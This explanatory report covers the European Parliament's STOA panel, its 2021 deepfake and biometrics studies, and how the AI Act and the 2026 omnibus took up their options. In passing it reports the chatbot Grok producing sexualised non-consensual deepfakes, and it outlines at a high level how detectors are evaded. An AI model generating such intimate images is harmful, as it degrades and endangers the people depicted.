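# The European Parliament's STOA panel on deepfakes, biometrics and generative AI

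## What STOA and C4AI are and how their studies reach legislators

The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, or STOA, is a group of members of the European Parliament who commission independent expert assessments of new technology for the whole Parliament. These assessments include measures that members might take in response. The Parliament set up the panel in 1987, and its initials come from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. Since 2019 its subjects have included three that EU lawmakers were trying to regulate at the same time: deepfakes, which are audio or video that AI has made or altered to show people saying or doing things they never said or did; the identification of people by their faces and bodies; and generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code on request.

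At the end of 2021 the panel had 27 members from 11 committees, according to STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), and STOA gave the same figures for 2022. Six members sat on the industry and research committee, three on the internal market committee and one on the civil liberties committee. The last two committees led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, so only four of the 27 members sat on a lead committee.

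A Bureau of four runs the panel: a chair, two vice-chairs and the Parliament Vice-President responsible for STOA. Terms in the elected posts last two and a half years, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament’s Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024). Christian Ehler, a German member of the centre-right EPP group, won a second term as chair on 24 October 2024, with Lina Gálvez and Ivars Ijabs as vice-chairs, according to Filote and Furman's *Linking tech, science & policy* (2024).

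### How a study is made

Most STOA studies are technology assessments. STOA defines technology assessment as the study of the effects of new technology on society, with the aim of helping to form public and political opinion. The method therefore includes talking to the people a technology affects and publicising the results. STOA also does scientific foresight, which examines what could happen in the longer run and how to prepare for it. Of the 21 studies it published in 2021, 17 were technology assessments and four were foresight studies. The total fell to 14 in 2022.

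Some projects start with a request from a committee, as two of the 2021 studies did when the subcommittee on security and defence asked for them. One or two panel members take charge as "lead members", and outside authors usually do the research and writing under contract. The study sets out its methods and findings, then assesses several policy options, which are measures that legislators could take but that the Parliament has not endorsed. A four-page "options brief" summarises these for members with less time. The panel also hears a presentation of the study, either before or after publication. It heard about the 2021 deepfake study three months after publication, and about a study of future battlefields shortly before publication.

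STOA studies carry a standard notice that the authors alone are responsible for the content and that their opinions are not an official position of the Parliament. The notice is easy to overlook because the Parliament's name is on the cover, but it means that attributing a study's recommendations to the European Parliament is nearly always wrong.

STOA spends little on each study. The Parliament's 2021 budget allowed up to €650,000 for STOA's activities, and STOA committed €428,120 of it, or 66%, to 17 projects along with workshops, peer review and cooperation with other bodies. That is an average of at most about €25,000 a project. Two new studies went to firms and institutes on a standing list of 18 contractors and took 41.2% of the committed money, or roughly €88,000 each. The other 15 projects were contracted through negotiation with a single candidate, which is quicker to arrange, and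 shared 40.5%, or under €12,000 each. Peer review of the outsourced work took 0.3%, or about €1,300, though some reviewing may have been done for free, so this figure doesn't show that the studies went unchecked.

A study has no formal standing in the legislative procedure. It reaches legislators through the panel members, who take it back to their own committees, and through STOA's publicity. STOA's annual report lists the committees and draft laws relevant to each project. For the deepfake study, it listed five committees and three draft laws, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These lists show where STOA expected a study to be useful, but they are not evidence that anyone used it. STOA also holds workshops, where members can question experts and sometimes a European Commissioner, and publishes two-page notes with titles that begin "What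 if". One of the ten notes from 2021 was about what would happen if deepfakes made people doubt everything they see and hear.

STOA itself claims a larger influence, saying that its work had been "feeding the discussions" in the Parliament towards the AI Act. The claim appears in the European Science-Media Hub's *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the Hub is part of STOA's own secretariat.

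### From disinformation to a Centre for Artificial Intelligence

STOA's work on manipulated media began in 2019 with two studies on disinformation. In *Automated tackling of disinformation*, Alexandre Alaphilippe and colleagues described the threats from false content online and the technical and legal ways to detect and contain it. In *Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence*, Chris Marsden and Trisha Meyer examined how platforms' use of automated tools to find and remove such content affects free expression and media pluralism. They advised against rules that would push platforms towards more automated moderation without strong human review and a right of appeal, and preferred media literacy and a plural press as remedies. They discussed AI mainly as a tool for policing speech, while STOA's deepfake study two years later covered its use in making false content.

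STOA launched its Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) on 19 December 2019 to step up its work on AI. *STOA releases its second series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Lekaviciute, 2022), an article on the Parliament's research blog, puts the founding in early 2020. According to *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces* (García Higuera, 2020), Eva Kaili, the Greek member who then chaired STOA, said the centre would promote "public trust, transparency and reflection" on the development of AI and help EU policy-makers with legislation.

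C4AI seems to have been a name for STOA's AI work, with a web page, more than an office with its own staff. STOA's 2021 staff list has a separate heading for the European Science-Media Hub but none for C4AI. When STOA described the centre's busy year, it pointed to the studies and events it had already listed as its own.

The web page offered members a glossary, an overview of EU policy documents on AI, and a list of publications that STOA updated from time to time. The list also included work by other parts of the Parliament's research service. The January 2021 edition of STOA's *AI Repository* (2021) begins with a study of AI in road transport by the European Added Value Unit, which is not part of STOA. STOA's *AI Repository* (2022) also mixes STOA studies with other units' work. Each entry has a label giving its origin, but a reader who found a document through C4AI could easily mistake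 it for STOA's.

C4AI's main outside partner was the OECD's Global Parliamentary Network, which connects legislators from 42 countries. The network's AI group met online with STOA on 2 December 2020 to announce the partnership. The plans included a "Legislative Observatory on AI" and joint communication projects. Most of what STOA later reported from the partnership was podcasts, with three episodes in 2021 and a second series of four in 2022. One of the 2022 episodes discussed how the proposed AI Act might set different rules for public bodies and private companies that use emotion recognition or live biometric identification.

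STOA also appointed an International Advisory Board in 2020, focused particularly on AI and C4AI. Its 31 members came from universities, companies, civil society and international organisations. They discussed the proposed AI Act with the panel in June 2021, broadly supported it and raised several points for further thought.

It is unclear whether C4AI still exists under that name. Lekaviciute used the name in October 2022, describing the centre's work in the present tense. STOA's current web page on the subject, *AI-related activities*, does not use the name, but it gives its aim as contributing to "the quality and coherence of discussion and policy-making", the same words Lekaviciute used for C4AI's aim. So the function has survived, and STOA most likely stopped using the name, though there is no record of a formal decision to close or rename the centre.

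### The Parliament's other research bodies

STOA is one of several sources of research inside the Parliament, and outsiders often confuse them. The panel's secretariat is the Scientific Foresight Unit, which belongs to the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research department. Other parts of EPRS work independently of the panel. The Members' Research Service, for example, writes short briefings that explain draft laws and track their progress. The panel does not commission these briefings, and they have no lead member.

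The policy departments are outside EPRS and commission studies when a committee asks for them. *Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence* (Eager, Whittle and Smit, 2020), for example, compared the EU's technology and regulation with those of competing countries. The industry committee requested the study, a policy department supplied it, and outside consultants wrote it. Like a STOA study, it has outside authors and the Parliament's name on the front, but it was produced for one committee's work, whereas STOA serves the Parliament as a whole.

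Political groups, which are the Parliament's party blocs, also publish and pay for research, and they have partisan interests. An EPP Group paper on AI is plainly partisan: it refers to "our Members" and praises their part in the Parliament's special committee on the subject. A study that a group has commissioned from academics is easier to mistake for neutral advice, because the group's name may appear only in small print while "European Parliament" appears in every citation.

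### The AI Act and its dates

Most of this advice can be measured against the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the act in April 2021, while the deepfake study was under way. The Council, where national governments sit, agreed on its position in December 2022. The Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, and the two reached a political agreement that December, according to *European approach to AI* (2024). The act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

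The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. It prohibits the riskiest practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, and several concern biometrics: scraping the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases, recognising emotions at work or in education, sorting people by bodily data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, which the act allows in some exceptional cases. High-risk systems are lawful if their makers and users meet requirements on, for example, documentation, quality management and conformity assessment. They include software that sorts job applications or scores exams, and the forms of biometric identification and emotion recognition that the act does not ban. A further tier carries only transparency duties, and the act does not regulate systems below it. Deepfakes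 belong mainly in this transparency tier, which is meant to let people tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at something a machine made.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a chapter of their own. It was not in the Commission's proposal. The Council and the Parliament added it during the negotiations, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The same guide, which the Members' Research Service last updated in October 2026, gives the dates on which the rules take effect:

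| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-made content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
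| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The last three rows come from the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The European Commission issued the AI part on 19 November 2025 as its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give this delay as a main reason for the changes, along with the slow creation of supervisory bodies in the member states.

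Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. It included the ban on "nudification" in response to a scandal over the chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), on 16 June (official record of the European Parliament, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (record of the Council of the EU, 2026). The EPRS guide gives 29 May as the date both institutions adopted the law, which must be a mistake. The two institutions signed it on 8 July and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rest of the package, which would amend the EU's data protection and cybersecurity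 laws among others, was still under negotiation then.

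## The 2021 deepfake study and what became of its proposals

STOA published its main work on deepfakes in July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), by van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues, describes how people make deepfakes, what harm deepfakes can do and what legal protection victims had at the time. It also lists 35 policy options. Its seven authors worked at four research institutes in the Netherlands, Germany and the Czech Republic, the first three at the Dutch Rathenau Institute.

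The study relies mostly on existing work. The authors searched for academic articles from 2019 to 2021, reviewed 35 reports by bodies such as Europol and NATO, and browsed online forums where people share deepfake software. They also interviewed nine experts, including a Europol official, a lawyer and the co-founder of Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes. None of the nine worked for a large online platform. Three outside reviewers commented on the draft options. Eight of the interviews took place before the AI Act proposal appeared on 21 April 2021, so the study's comments on its wording must come mainly from the authors and the reviewers.

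The 2021 study's definition of a deepfake covers only fakes that seem authentic and feature people. The AI Act's definition also includes fake places and events, so a convincing AI image of a burning parliament building is a deepfake in EU law but not in the study. The authors also saw a problem with putting any such definition into law, because whether a video seems authentic depends on the viewer and what they already know.

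### How deepfakes work and why detectors fail

One of the two techniques the study describes is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two programs that train against each other. The generator learns from a large set of images, such as portraits, and produces new ones. The discriminator classifies each image as real or forged. Whenever it detects a forgery, the generator adjusts, and after many rounds the generator can produce lifelike portraits of people who do not exist.

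Autoencoders are the usual tool for swapping or animating faces. The software first finds and aligns the face in every frame of two videos, one of the target and one of somebody else. It then learns how the target's features move together, for example how the mouth and eyebrows change in a smile. Finally, it detects the expression in each frame of the other video and redraws the target's face with that expression. More pictures of the target give better results, which is one reason celebrities were the first victims.

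Detection software looks for signs such as a lack of blinking, lips out of step with the sound, or a blurred edge around an altered face. Researchers often measure its performance on a shared collection of known deepfakes, such as FaceForensics++, which has 1.8 million samples. A high score may not carry over to other deepfakes, because a detector is often good at spotting only one kind. Van Huijstee and colleagues cited experiments in which simple changes to a fake drastically reduced a detector's reliability. Social media and chat apps also compress uploads, which can destroy the fine detail a detector needs. Many phone cameras apply filters to every picture by default, so even a genuine photo may have been manipulated to some degree.

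GANs are another reason for pessimism about detection, because a better detector can serve as a better discriminator and so help train the next generation of fakes. The study concluded that detection tools will "by definition" work only for a limited time. That seems too strong, since a forger needs access to a detector, or something like it, to train against it. That need for access explains one of the study's stranger options, restricting who may have the best detectors.

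### The harms and the five-year forecast

The study sorts the harms of deepfakes into psychological, financial and societal ones. Deepfakes can humiliate or intimidate the people they depict. Criminals can also use them for extortion and fraud, as when they cloned an executive's voice to make an energy firm transfer money to a Hungarian bank account. The societal harms include damage to elections, courts and trust in the news.

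One deepfake can cause several of these harms, and the study traced how harm spreads from a person to a group and then to society. Suppose someone fabricates a recording of a politician discussing bribes, and the politician may go to prison as a result. Courts then have to spend more on authenticating recordings, or stop relying on them. If such cases become common, people start to doubt every recording, and guilty defendants can dismiss real evidence as fake, which legal scholars call the "liar's dividend".

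By 2021 there was already strong evidence that deepfakes harmed individuals. Sensity estimated that 90% to 95% of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, about 90% of it aimed at women, and a single chatbot on the messaging app Telegram had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. The evidence of wider, political harm is weaker. In Gabon, a rumour that a 2018 video of the president was a deepfake contributed to a failed coup in January 2019. The study describes a 2019 sex video that shook Malaysia's government as a deepfake, but it cites an article whose headline is a question about whether the video was real. Several European politicians thought a Russian opposition figure they had met on a video call was a deepfake, but the caller was probably a look-alike.

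None of these cases shows that a deepfake did political damage. They fit better with another of the study's claims, that the mere possibility of deepfakes makes people distrust real recordings. In one experiment cited in the study, people who knew that a political video might be fake began to distrust all the videos they saw, including the real ones.

The study also predicted that within five years, malicious use of deepfakes would probably go from a high-impact but low-likelihood risk to one of "moderate to high likelihood". It forecast that deepfake tools would become easy to use and appear in mainstream software and everyday social media.

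The forecast was right about sexual deepfakes. A surge in sexualised deepfakes, including those made by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, prompted the EU's 2026 ban on systems that make them, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. An image generator inside a large social network is close to what the study described. But without figures, the surge can't show how likely abuse has become, and the study never defined "moderate" or "high", so the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong. The Grok case also shows nothing about fraud, elections or court evidence.

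The starting point that the risk was of low likelihood is also questionable, since one chatbot alone had already affected 100,000 women by 2021. The study seems to refer to high-profile incidents, which were indeed rare.

### What EU law did with the options

*Tackling deepfakes in European policy* groups most of its options into five stages, which it calls dimensions: the technology and its makers, the creation of a particular fake, its circulation online, the target it depicts, and the audience. It adds a few institutional measures and presents all the options without favouring any.

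Many of the study's ideas were not new in July 2021, so their resemblance to later law is weak evidence that the study influenced it. The Parliament had asked for labels on deepfakes in February 2019. The study noted that the Commission's proposals for the AI Act and the Digital Services Act already covered some of its options.

The study suggested prohibiting certain uses of deepfakes, such as non-consensual pornography and political disinformation campaigns, but warned that any ban could deter legitimate expression. The AI Act of 2024 did not explicitly ban either use. The 2026 omnibus added a ban on sexual deepfakes, which has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

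*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new wording, which prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A companion clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers must also build in adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The ban therefore affects general image generators as well as dedicated nudification sites.

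The study's other suggested ban, on deepfakes in political advertising, has no counterpart in EU law. The 2024 regulation on political advertising requires transparency and limits the targeting of adverts, but does not prohibit deepfakes.

EU legislators did not class deepfake technology as high-risk. Doing so would have obliged its makers to assess risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. The 2021 proposal treated police software for detecting deepfakes as high-risk, while the tools for making them were subject only to a labelling rule. The final act's high-risk list no longer names deepfake detection, but it does include software that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence.

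**Duties on tool makers.** The 2021 AI Act proposal placed the labelling duty entirely on the person using the tool. The study offered the option of requiring providers to build labelling features into their tools. Article 50 of the final act similarly requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. Since 2 December 2026, this duty has also covered older systems. Viewers benefit from the mark only if a platform or app reads it and shows them the result.

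Whoever uses the tool is still responsible for the visible label, but the law moved towards the study's position on several points. The study had warned that the proposal exempted any deepfake needed for free expression, art or science, which might leave many unlabelled. Article 50 now requires some disclosure even for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, in a form that does not spoil the work. The exception for law enforcement remains. The study had also found no clear penalty for failing to label, and breaches of Article 50 can now bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

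They had also asked for guidance on what a label should look like. The Commission's first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, proposed a common icon. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that draft guidelines on the transparency duties had followed by July 2026.

The study suggested obliging platforms to run detection software, label the deepfakes it finds, remove deepfakes when victims report them and offer an appeal. The Digital Services Act lets users report illegal content and contest a platform's decisions, but both provisions were already in the Commission's 2020 proposal. Article 35, on how very large platforms should reduce the risks they create, is closer to the study's suggestions. Its list of possible measures includes prominent markings on deepfakes and an easy way for users to flag them. Legislators added that item during the negotiations.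 The article applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which may choose other measures if those suit the risk better.

**Criminal law and victim support.** The 2021 study proposed reviewing national criminal law and setting up bodies to give victims legal and psychological help. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women goes further on criminal law, as Article 5 requires member states to criminalise making and then publishing, without consent, material that falsely shows a person in sexually explicit activities, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive also requires specialist support for victims of online violence, including advice on getting material removed. Member states have until June 2027 to put it into national law.

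The study proposed adding facial and voice data to the special categories that get extra protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but no EU law has done so. The GDPR gives biometric data this protection only when it is used to identify someone, so not every photograph or recording qualifies.

### One case under two sets of laws

The study's seventh chapter works through an imaginary case. An investigative journalist has written about a corruption scandal involving several politicians. A friend tells her that a pornographic video of her is circulating online. Somebody has put her face on another woman's body to discredit her.

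In 2021 she had several rights in theory. The creator had processed her personal data without consent, so she could demand deletion under the GDPR. Most member states gave people some protection over the use of their image. The owner of the original film could claim copyright, and the performer whose body appeared in it could claim image rights. But no EU law specifically made the video a crime, and national laws differed. Germany, for example, prohibited distributing such a video but not making it.

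The victim's main difficulty was enforcement. Only the perpetrator was liable, and perpetrators often hide their identity too well for the police or platforms to find them. Platforms had to remove illegal content once they knew about it, but EU law did not clearly define illegal content, and the victim usually had to flag the video and argue for its removal. Van Huijstee and colleagues doubted that the law should put this burden on someone the video had just traumatised.

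By December 2026 the company behind the software may be liable as well. Selling a system in the EU is illegal if it generates such videos without effective safeguards. This is the biggest change, because a company is usually easier to find than an anonymous user. It may not help much at first. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible in the EU, but that was one day after the ban began, so it is weak evidence of how enforcement will go. The ban will be harder to enforce against free software that people have already downloaded.

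Until the directive's deadline in June 2027, the perpetrator's legal position depends on the country. After that, publishing the video should be a crime everywhere the directive applies, though making one and keeping it private need not be. The AI Act's ban also covers use, but the act exempts individuals from users' obligations when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so it is doubtful how far the ban reaches a private person with a grudge. The labelling rules do not help the journalist because, as the 2021 study pointed out, such a video causes harm even when it is labelled.

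She can now report the video through a standard procedure, and the platform must give reasons for its decision. If she reports it through an organisation with "trusted flagger" status, the platform must prioritise the report. Anonymity remains an obstacle, because the new criminal offence is of little use to her if nobody can identify the person who made the video.

### Reception and the contested options

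Much of the early publicity for the study came from inside the Parliament. Boucher (2021), who managed the project for STOA, announced it on the Parliament's research blog in *New STOA study on deepfakes and European policy*. STOA's "What if" note on deepfakes followed in September 2021 and discussed the concern about trust raised in the study.

The European Science-Media Hub, part of STOA's secretariat, covered the study in an article that claimed its findings "directly support" the two draft laws. The Hub also said those laws tackled deepfakes from five angles, which are the study's five dimensions. Neither statement is evidence that legislators used the study. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the 2026 ban to Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the omnibus through the Parliament. The study had mentioned such a ban five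 years earlier, but it was referring to proposals already made in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States.

The four-page options brief, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), differs slightly from the full study in what it proposes. The study called for a "critical discussion" of online anonymity, noting that anonymity shields malicious users but also protects activists and whistleblowers. The brief turned this into "Lift some degree of anonymity". It also says that some deepfakes seem to meet the criteria for high-risk systems, which the AI Act allows but regulates, whereas the corresponding passage in the study argued that they meet the conditions for prohibited systems.

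Both documents mention a milder version of the anonymity option, in which users would identify themselves only before uploading certain kinds of content. The Parliament voted for a similar rule in January 2022 as part of its position on the Digital Services Act. It would have required people who upload to pornography platforms to verify an email address and phone number, but it was dropped during negotiations with the Council.

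The study itself called restricting detection tools "controversial", because people without access could not protect themselves. The option also conflicts with others on the list. The study proposed that platforms report publicly on how their detection systems perform, but platforms can't run the best detectors if only the police may have them. The Commission's draft code of practice instead asked AI providers to offer free detectors to the public.

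In the Hub's own article, Van Huijstee said that platforms should have to label deepfakes automatically. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert at Deeptrace (Sensity's former name), objected that existing detectors were neither scalable nor robust enough for large platforms, as the study's chapter on detection also implies. He also warned that teaching the public about deepfakes in detail could tempt some people to make them. The study's own evidence suggests another risk of public education, since the experiment on political videos found that warnings made viewers more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake. The study partly allowed for this by recommending that media literacy courses spend less time on spotting fakes and more on judging what to trust.

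## The 2021 biometrics studies and the AI Act's rules on surveillance

The deepfake study proposed special legal protection for face and voice data. Two other studies from 2021 dealt directly with biometrics, technology that measures people's bodies and behaviour. Only the second was a STOA study.

The law professor Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller published *Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection* in August 2021. They wrote it for the Parliament's Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs, at the request of the legal affairs and petitions committees (Pingen, *Study on Biometric Recognition and Behavioural Detection*, 2021). STOA commissioned the other study, *Person identification, human rights and ethical principles*, from Gloria González Fuster and Michalina Nadolna Peeters. According to STOA, Eva Kaili was the study's lead member, and the panel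 heard a presentation of it on 15 October 2021, two months before publication. Both studies appeared after the Commission had proposed the AI Act and commented on its wording.

### Identification, categorisation and detection

Wendehorst and Duller divided biometric techniques into three groups. Identification matches a person to a stored record. Categorisation uses lasting traits to put a person into a group, such as an age band or an airport's risk class. Detection infers a temporary condition, such as fear, fatigue, illness or an intention to commit a crime.

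The particular problem with identification is enrolment, when a system turns someone's face or fingerprint into a digital template. Anyone who later obtains the template can recognise that person anywhere and for any purpose, and the person can't change their face to avoid it. Security Delta's *Trends in Security Information*, which gives no source but closely matches Pingen's summary of the study, adds that most other objections to identifying people in public are not specific to biometrics, since they also apply to tracking a crowd by its phones.

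The problems with categorisation lie in the choice of categories and the conclusions people draw from them. For example, an employer might sort job applicants by a trait irrelevant to the job. Whether software guesses a person's age from their wrinkles or their shopping history makes little ethical difference, because the harm comes mainly from the decision that follows.

Detection is more intrusive because it can pick up signals that people do not control or even notice. It might reveal an illness to someone who did not know they had it. Security Delta's text singles out systems that detect emotions, thoughts and intentions, and raises the possibility of new rights to mental privacy and mental integrity.

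That last concern assumes that the systems work. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites evidence that facial movements sometimes accompany emotions but are not a reliable sign of them across contexts. Biometric Update's *EAB seminar plays down EU Parliament's biometrics ethics concerns* reports that a speaker at a European Association for Biometrics seminar thought AI was unlikely to "read the minds" of individuals and wanted politicians to pay more attention to categorisation. But inaccuracy is a weak reason to leave detection unregulated, because if an employer rejects an applicant over a score that marks them as emotionally unstable, the applicant loses the job whether or not the score is right.

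Wendehorst and Duller supported the general approach of the AI Act proposal but thought it dealt with these problems inconsistently. According to JD Supra's *European Parliament publishes briefing*, they wanted the Act to also prohibit total surveillance of people's private or working lives and infringements of mental privacy and integrity. The Commission would update the list of prohibitions periodically, perhaps under Parliament's supervision. A new section on "restricted" applications would set limits on live identification, emotion recognition, categorisation and decisions based on biometric results. They also suggested automated tools for managing consent, so that people could withdraw it without contacting every company holding their data.

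When presenting the study, Wendehorst concluded that Europe should restrict biometric techniques and regulate them further, but not ban them, the University of Vienna reported.

Wendehorst and Duller's most important proposal was a separate term, "biometrics-based data", that would apply whether or not the data could identify someone. The GDPR counts data as biometric only if it can "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person, a test that *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, describes as capability-based. The 2021 AI Act proposal used the same definition, and defined emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as uses of biometric data. A system working from signals too coarse to identify anyone therefore fell outside both definitions, whatever it inferred. The reason for the new term, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament publishes study on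 biometric profiling*, was that most of the ethical problems come from how people use such data, not from its collection.

### STOA's argument about systems that identify nobody

González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters focused their study on the same gap. They argued that EU law on biometric data centres on identification, so it misses many current and expected systems that identify nobody but still seriously affect people's rights and democracy. The argument appears in the study's abstract, reproduced in *New study on biometrics & AI by STOA* by LSTS, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. For example, a billboard can choose its advert by a passer-by's apparent sex without identifying them.

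Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists five of the study's policy options:

- explicitly ban certain uses of live facial recognition;
- set the necessary safeguards for "real-time" identification at EU level;
- regulate "post" identification, which searches recordings, in the same way as "real-time" identification;
- ban systems that use biometric data to assign people to sensitive categories (the database prints "bi-directional data", surely a slip);
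- improve the way in which new AI systems come to count as high-risk.

The third option went further than the Commission's proposal, which prohibited some live identification by police but no searches of recordings.

PwC's *Rethinking biometrics in the age of AI* (2026) attributes much the same views to a European Parliament briefing of March 2025, without naming an author, but this briefing is probably part of the 2021 study. The sentence PwC quotes from it is almost identical to one in the 2021 abstract, and both contain the words "centred on the use of such data for identification purposes". PwC also says the briefing calls for strict regulation of, or bans on, emotion recognition, which would be odd in March 2025, a month after the AI Act's own partial ban took effect. Most likely, PwC read the options brief that accompanied the 2021 study and misdated it. If so, the views are those of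 González Fuster and Nadolna Peeters, not of the Parliament.

### A camera that names nobody

Suppose a shop installs a camera that estimates each customer's mood and ethnicity. It stores no names and does not compare faces with any database.

The 2021 proposal would have allowed a shop to use a camera that categorises customers, including by ethnicity, without identifying them. The ban on live identification would not have applied, because the camera identifies nobody. The proposal would have required the shop to tell customers that the system was running only if the camera's data was good enough to identify someone. Police could have used the ethnicity function without telling anyone, where the law permitted it for crime prevention. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace analysis suggests EU AI Act could curtail biometrics regulation* reports that the proposal classed categorisation as only a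 "limited risk". *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) found that the rules on emotion recognition and categorisation seemed too weak for the risks.

In June 2023 the Parliament tried to close the gap in nearly the same words as Wendehorst and Duller. Its negotiating position added three biometric definitions to the Commission's six, including "biometric-based data", according to Bird & Bird's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act*. *EU law and emotion data* (2023) explains that this term covered data from "physical, physiological or behavioral signals", even if the data could not identify anyone. The shared technical term suggests that somebody involved in drafting the Parliament's text knew the study, directly or at second hand. It is better evidence of influence than a shared call for a ban on facial recognition, since many people were calling for one.

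The term was dropped during negotiations with the Council, but the final Act has much the same effect. Article 3 still defines emotion recognition and categorisation by their use of biometric data, but its definition of biometric data no longer includes the identification test. The point is not quite settled, since a recital links the term "biometric data" to the GDPR. The data must still be personal data, so the Act's biometric rules don't apply to a system whose data nobody could connect to a person.

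What happens to the camera now depends on where it is and who runs it:

| Use of the camera | 2021 proposal, if the data could identify people | Final Act | Start of the final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop infers customers' emotions | Notice to customers | Notice, plus high-risk requirements | August 2026 for notice, December 2027 for the rest |
| An employer infers employees' emotions | Notice, plus high-risk requirements if it evaluates staff this way | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
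| A shop labels each customer by race | Notice to customers | Ban | February 2025 |
| Police label passers-by by race | No notice, where the law permits it for crime prevention | Probably no ban, but high-risk requirements | December 2027 |

The ban on categorisation is similar to STOA's option but narrower. It covers systems that "categorise individually natural persons" to infer their race, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the example of a system that infers people's sexual orientation from photos to target adverts at them. The ban might not cover a camera that only estimates the ethnic mix of a crowd, because it labels no individual. The list also includes race but not ethnic origin, although a court would probably not excuse a company for that reason.

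The exemption for the police is ambiguous. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Those last words could exempt all police categorisation, or only the sorting of datasets that the police already hold. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) uses this prohibition as one of its case studies of legal text that two AI models turned into conflicting sets of formal rules.

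For emotions, the final Act is stricter than the proposal, but its rules depend on the type of input. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the workplace ban to inferences from biometric data, so an employer may not infer employees' moods from their faces but could use software that infers them from the text of their emails. Horiuchi objects to this kind of rule in general, because two systems can give an employer the same judgement about the same person and yet fall under different laws. He would have the inference trigger the basic duties, and add stricter ones where the method is more invasive. This extends the STOA study's argument to systems that do not measure the body.

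### The dispute over identifying people in public

The data protection authorities asked for far more than either study proposed. On 21 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021). They called for a ban on the automated recognition of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voices, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals in publicly accessible spaces, in any context, which would have bound shops and stadiums as well as the police. They also asked for a ban on sorting people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation, so STOA's similar option in December was not new.

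The heads of the two bodies argued that remote identification in publicly accessible spaces meant "the end of anonymity in those places", Computer Weekly reported. A camera used to find one suspect has to scan every passing face, so limits on whom the police may look for do little to protect everyone else. Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021) quotes them calling a general ban "the necessary starting point" for preserving freedoms.

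The Parliament took a similar position on policing in October 2021, when it adopted a non-binding report calling for a ban on biometric mass surveillance by police. The vote was 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions. An attempt to delete the call for a ban failed by 403 to 259, according to Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member allied with the Greens, in Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*.

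The Greens/EFA group published its own study, *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU Member states*, on 25 October 2021. In it, Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues surveyed how authorities and companies were using remote identification, and where that use could turn into mass surveillance. They described four positions in the debate: active promotion, support with safeguards, a moratorium and an outright ban. According to ActuIA's account of the study, police in 11 member states, including France, Germany and Italy, were already using facial recognition on recordings in criminal investigations, and eight more countries were likely to follow.

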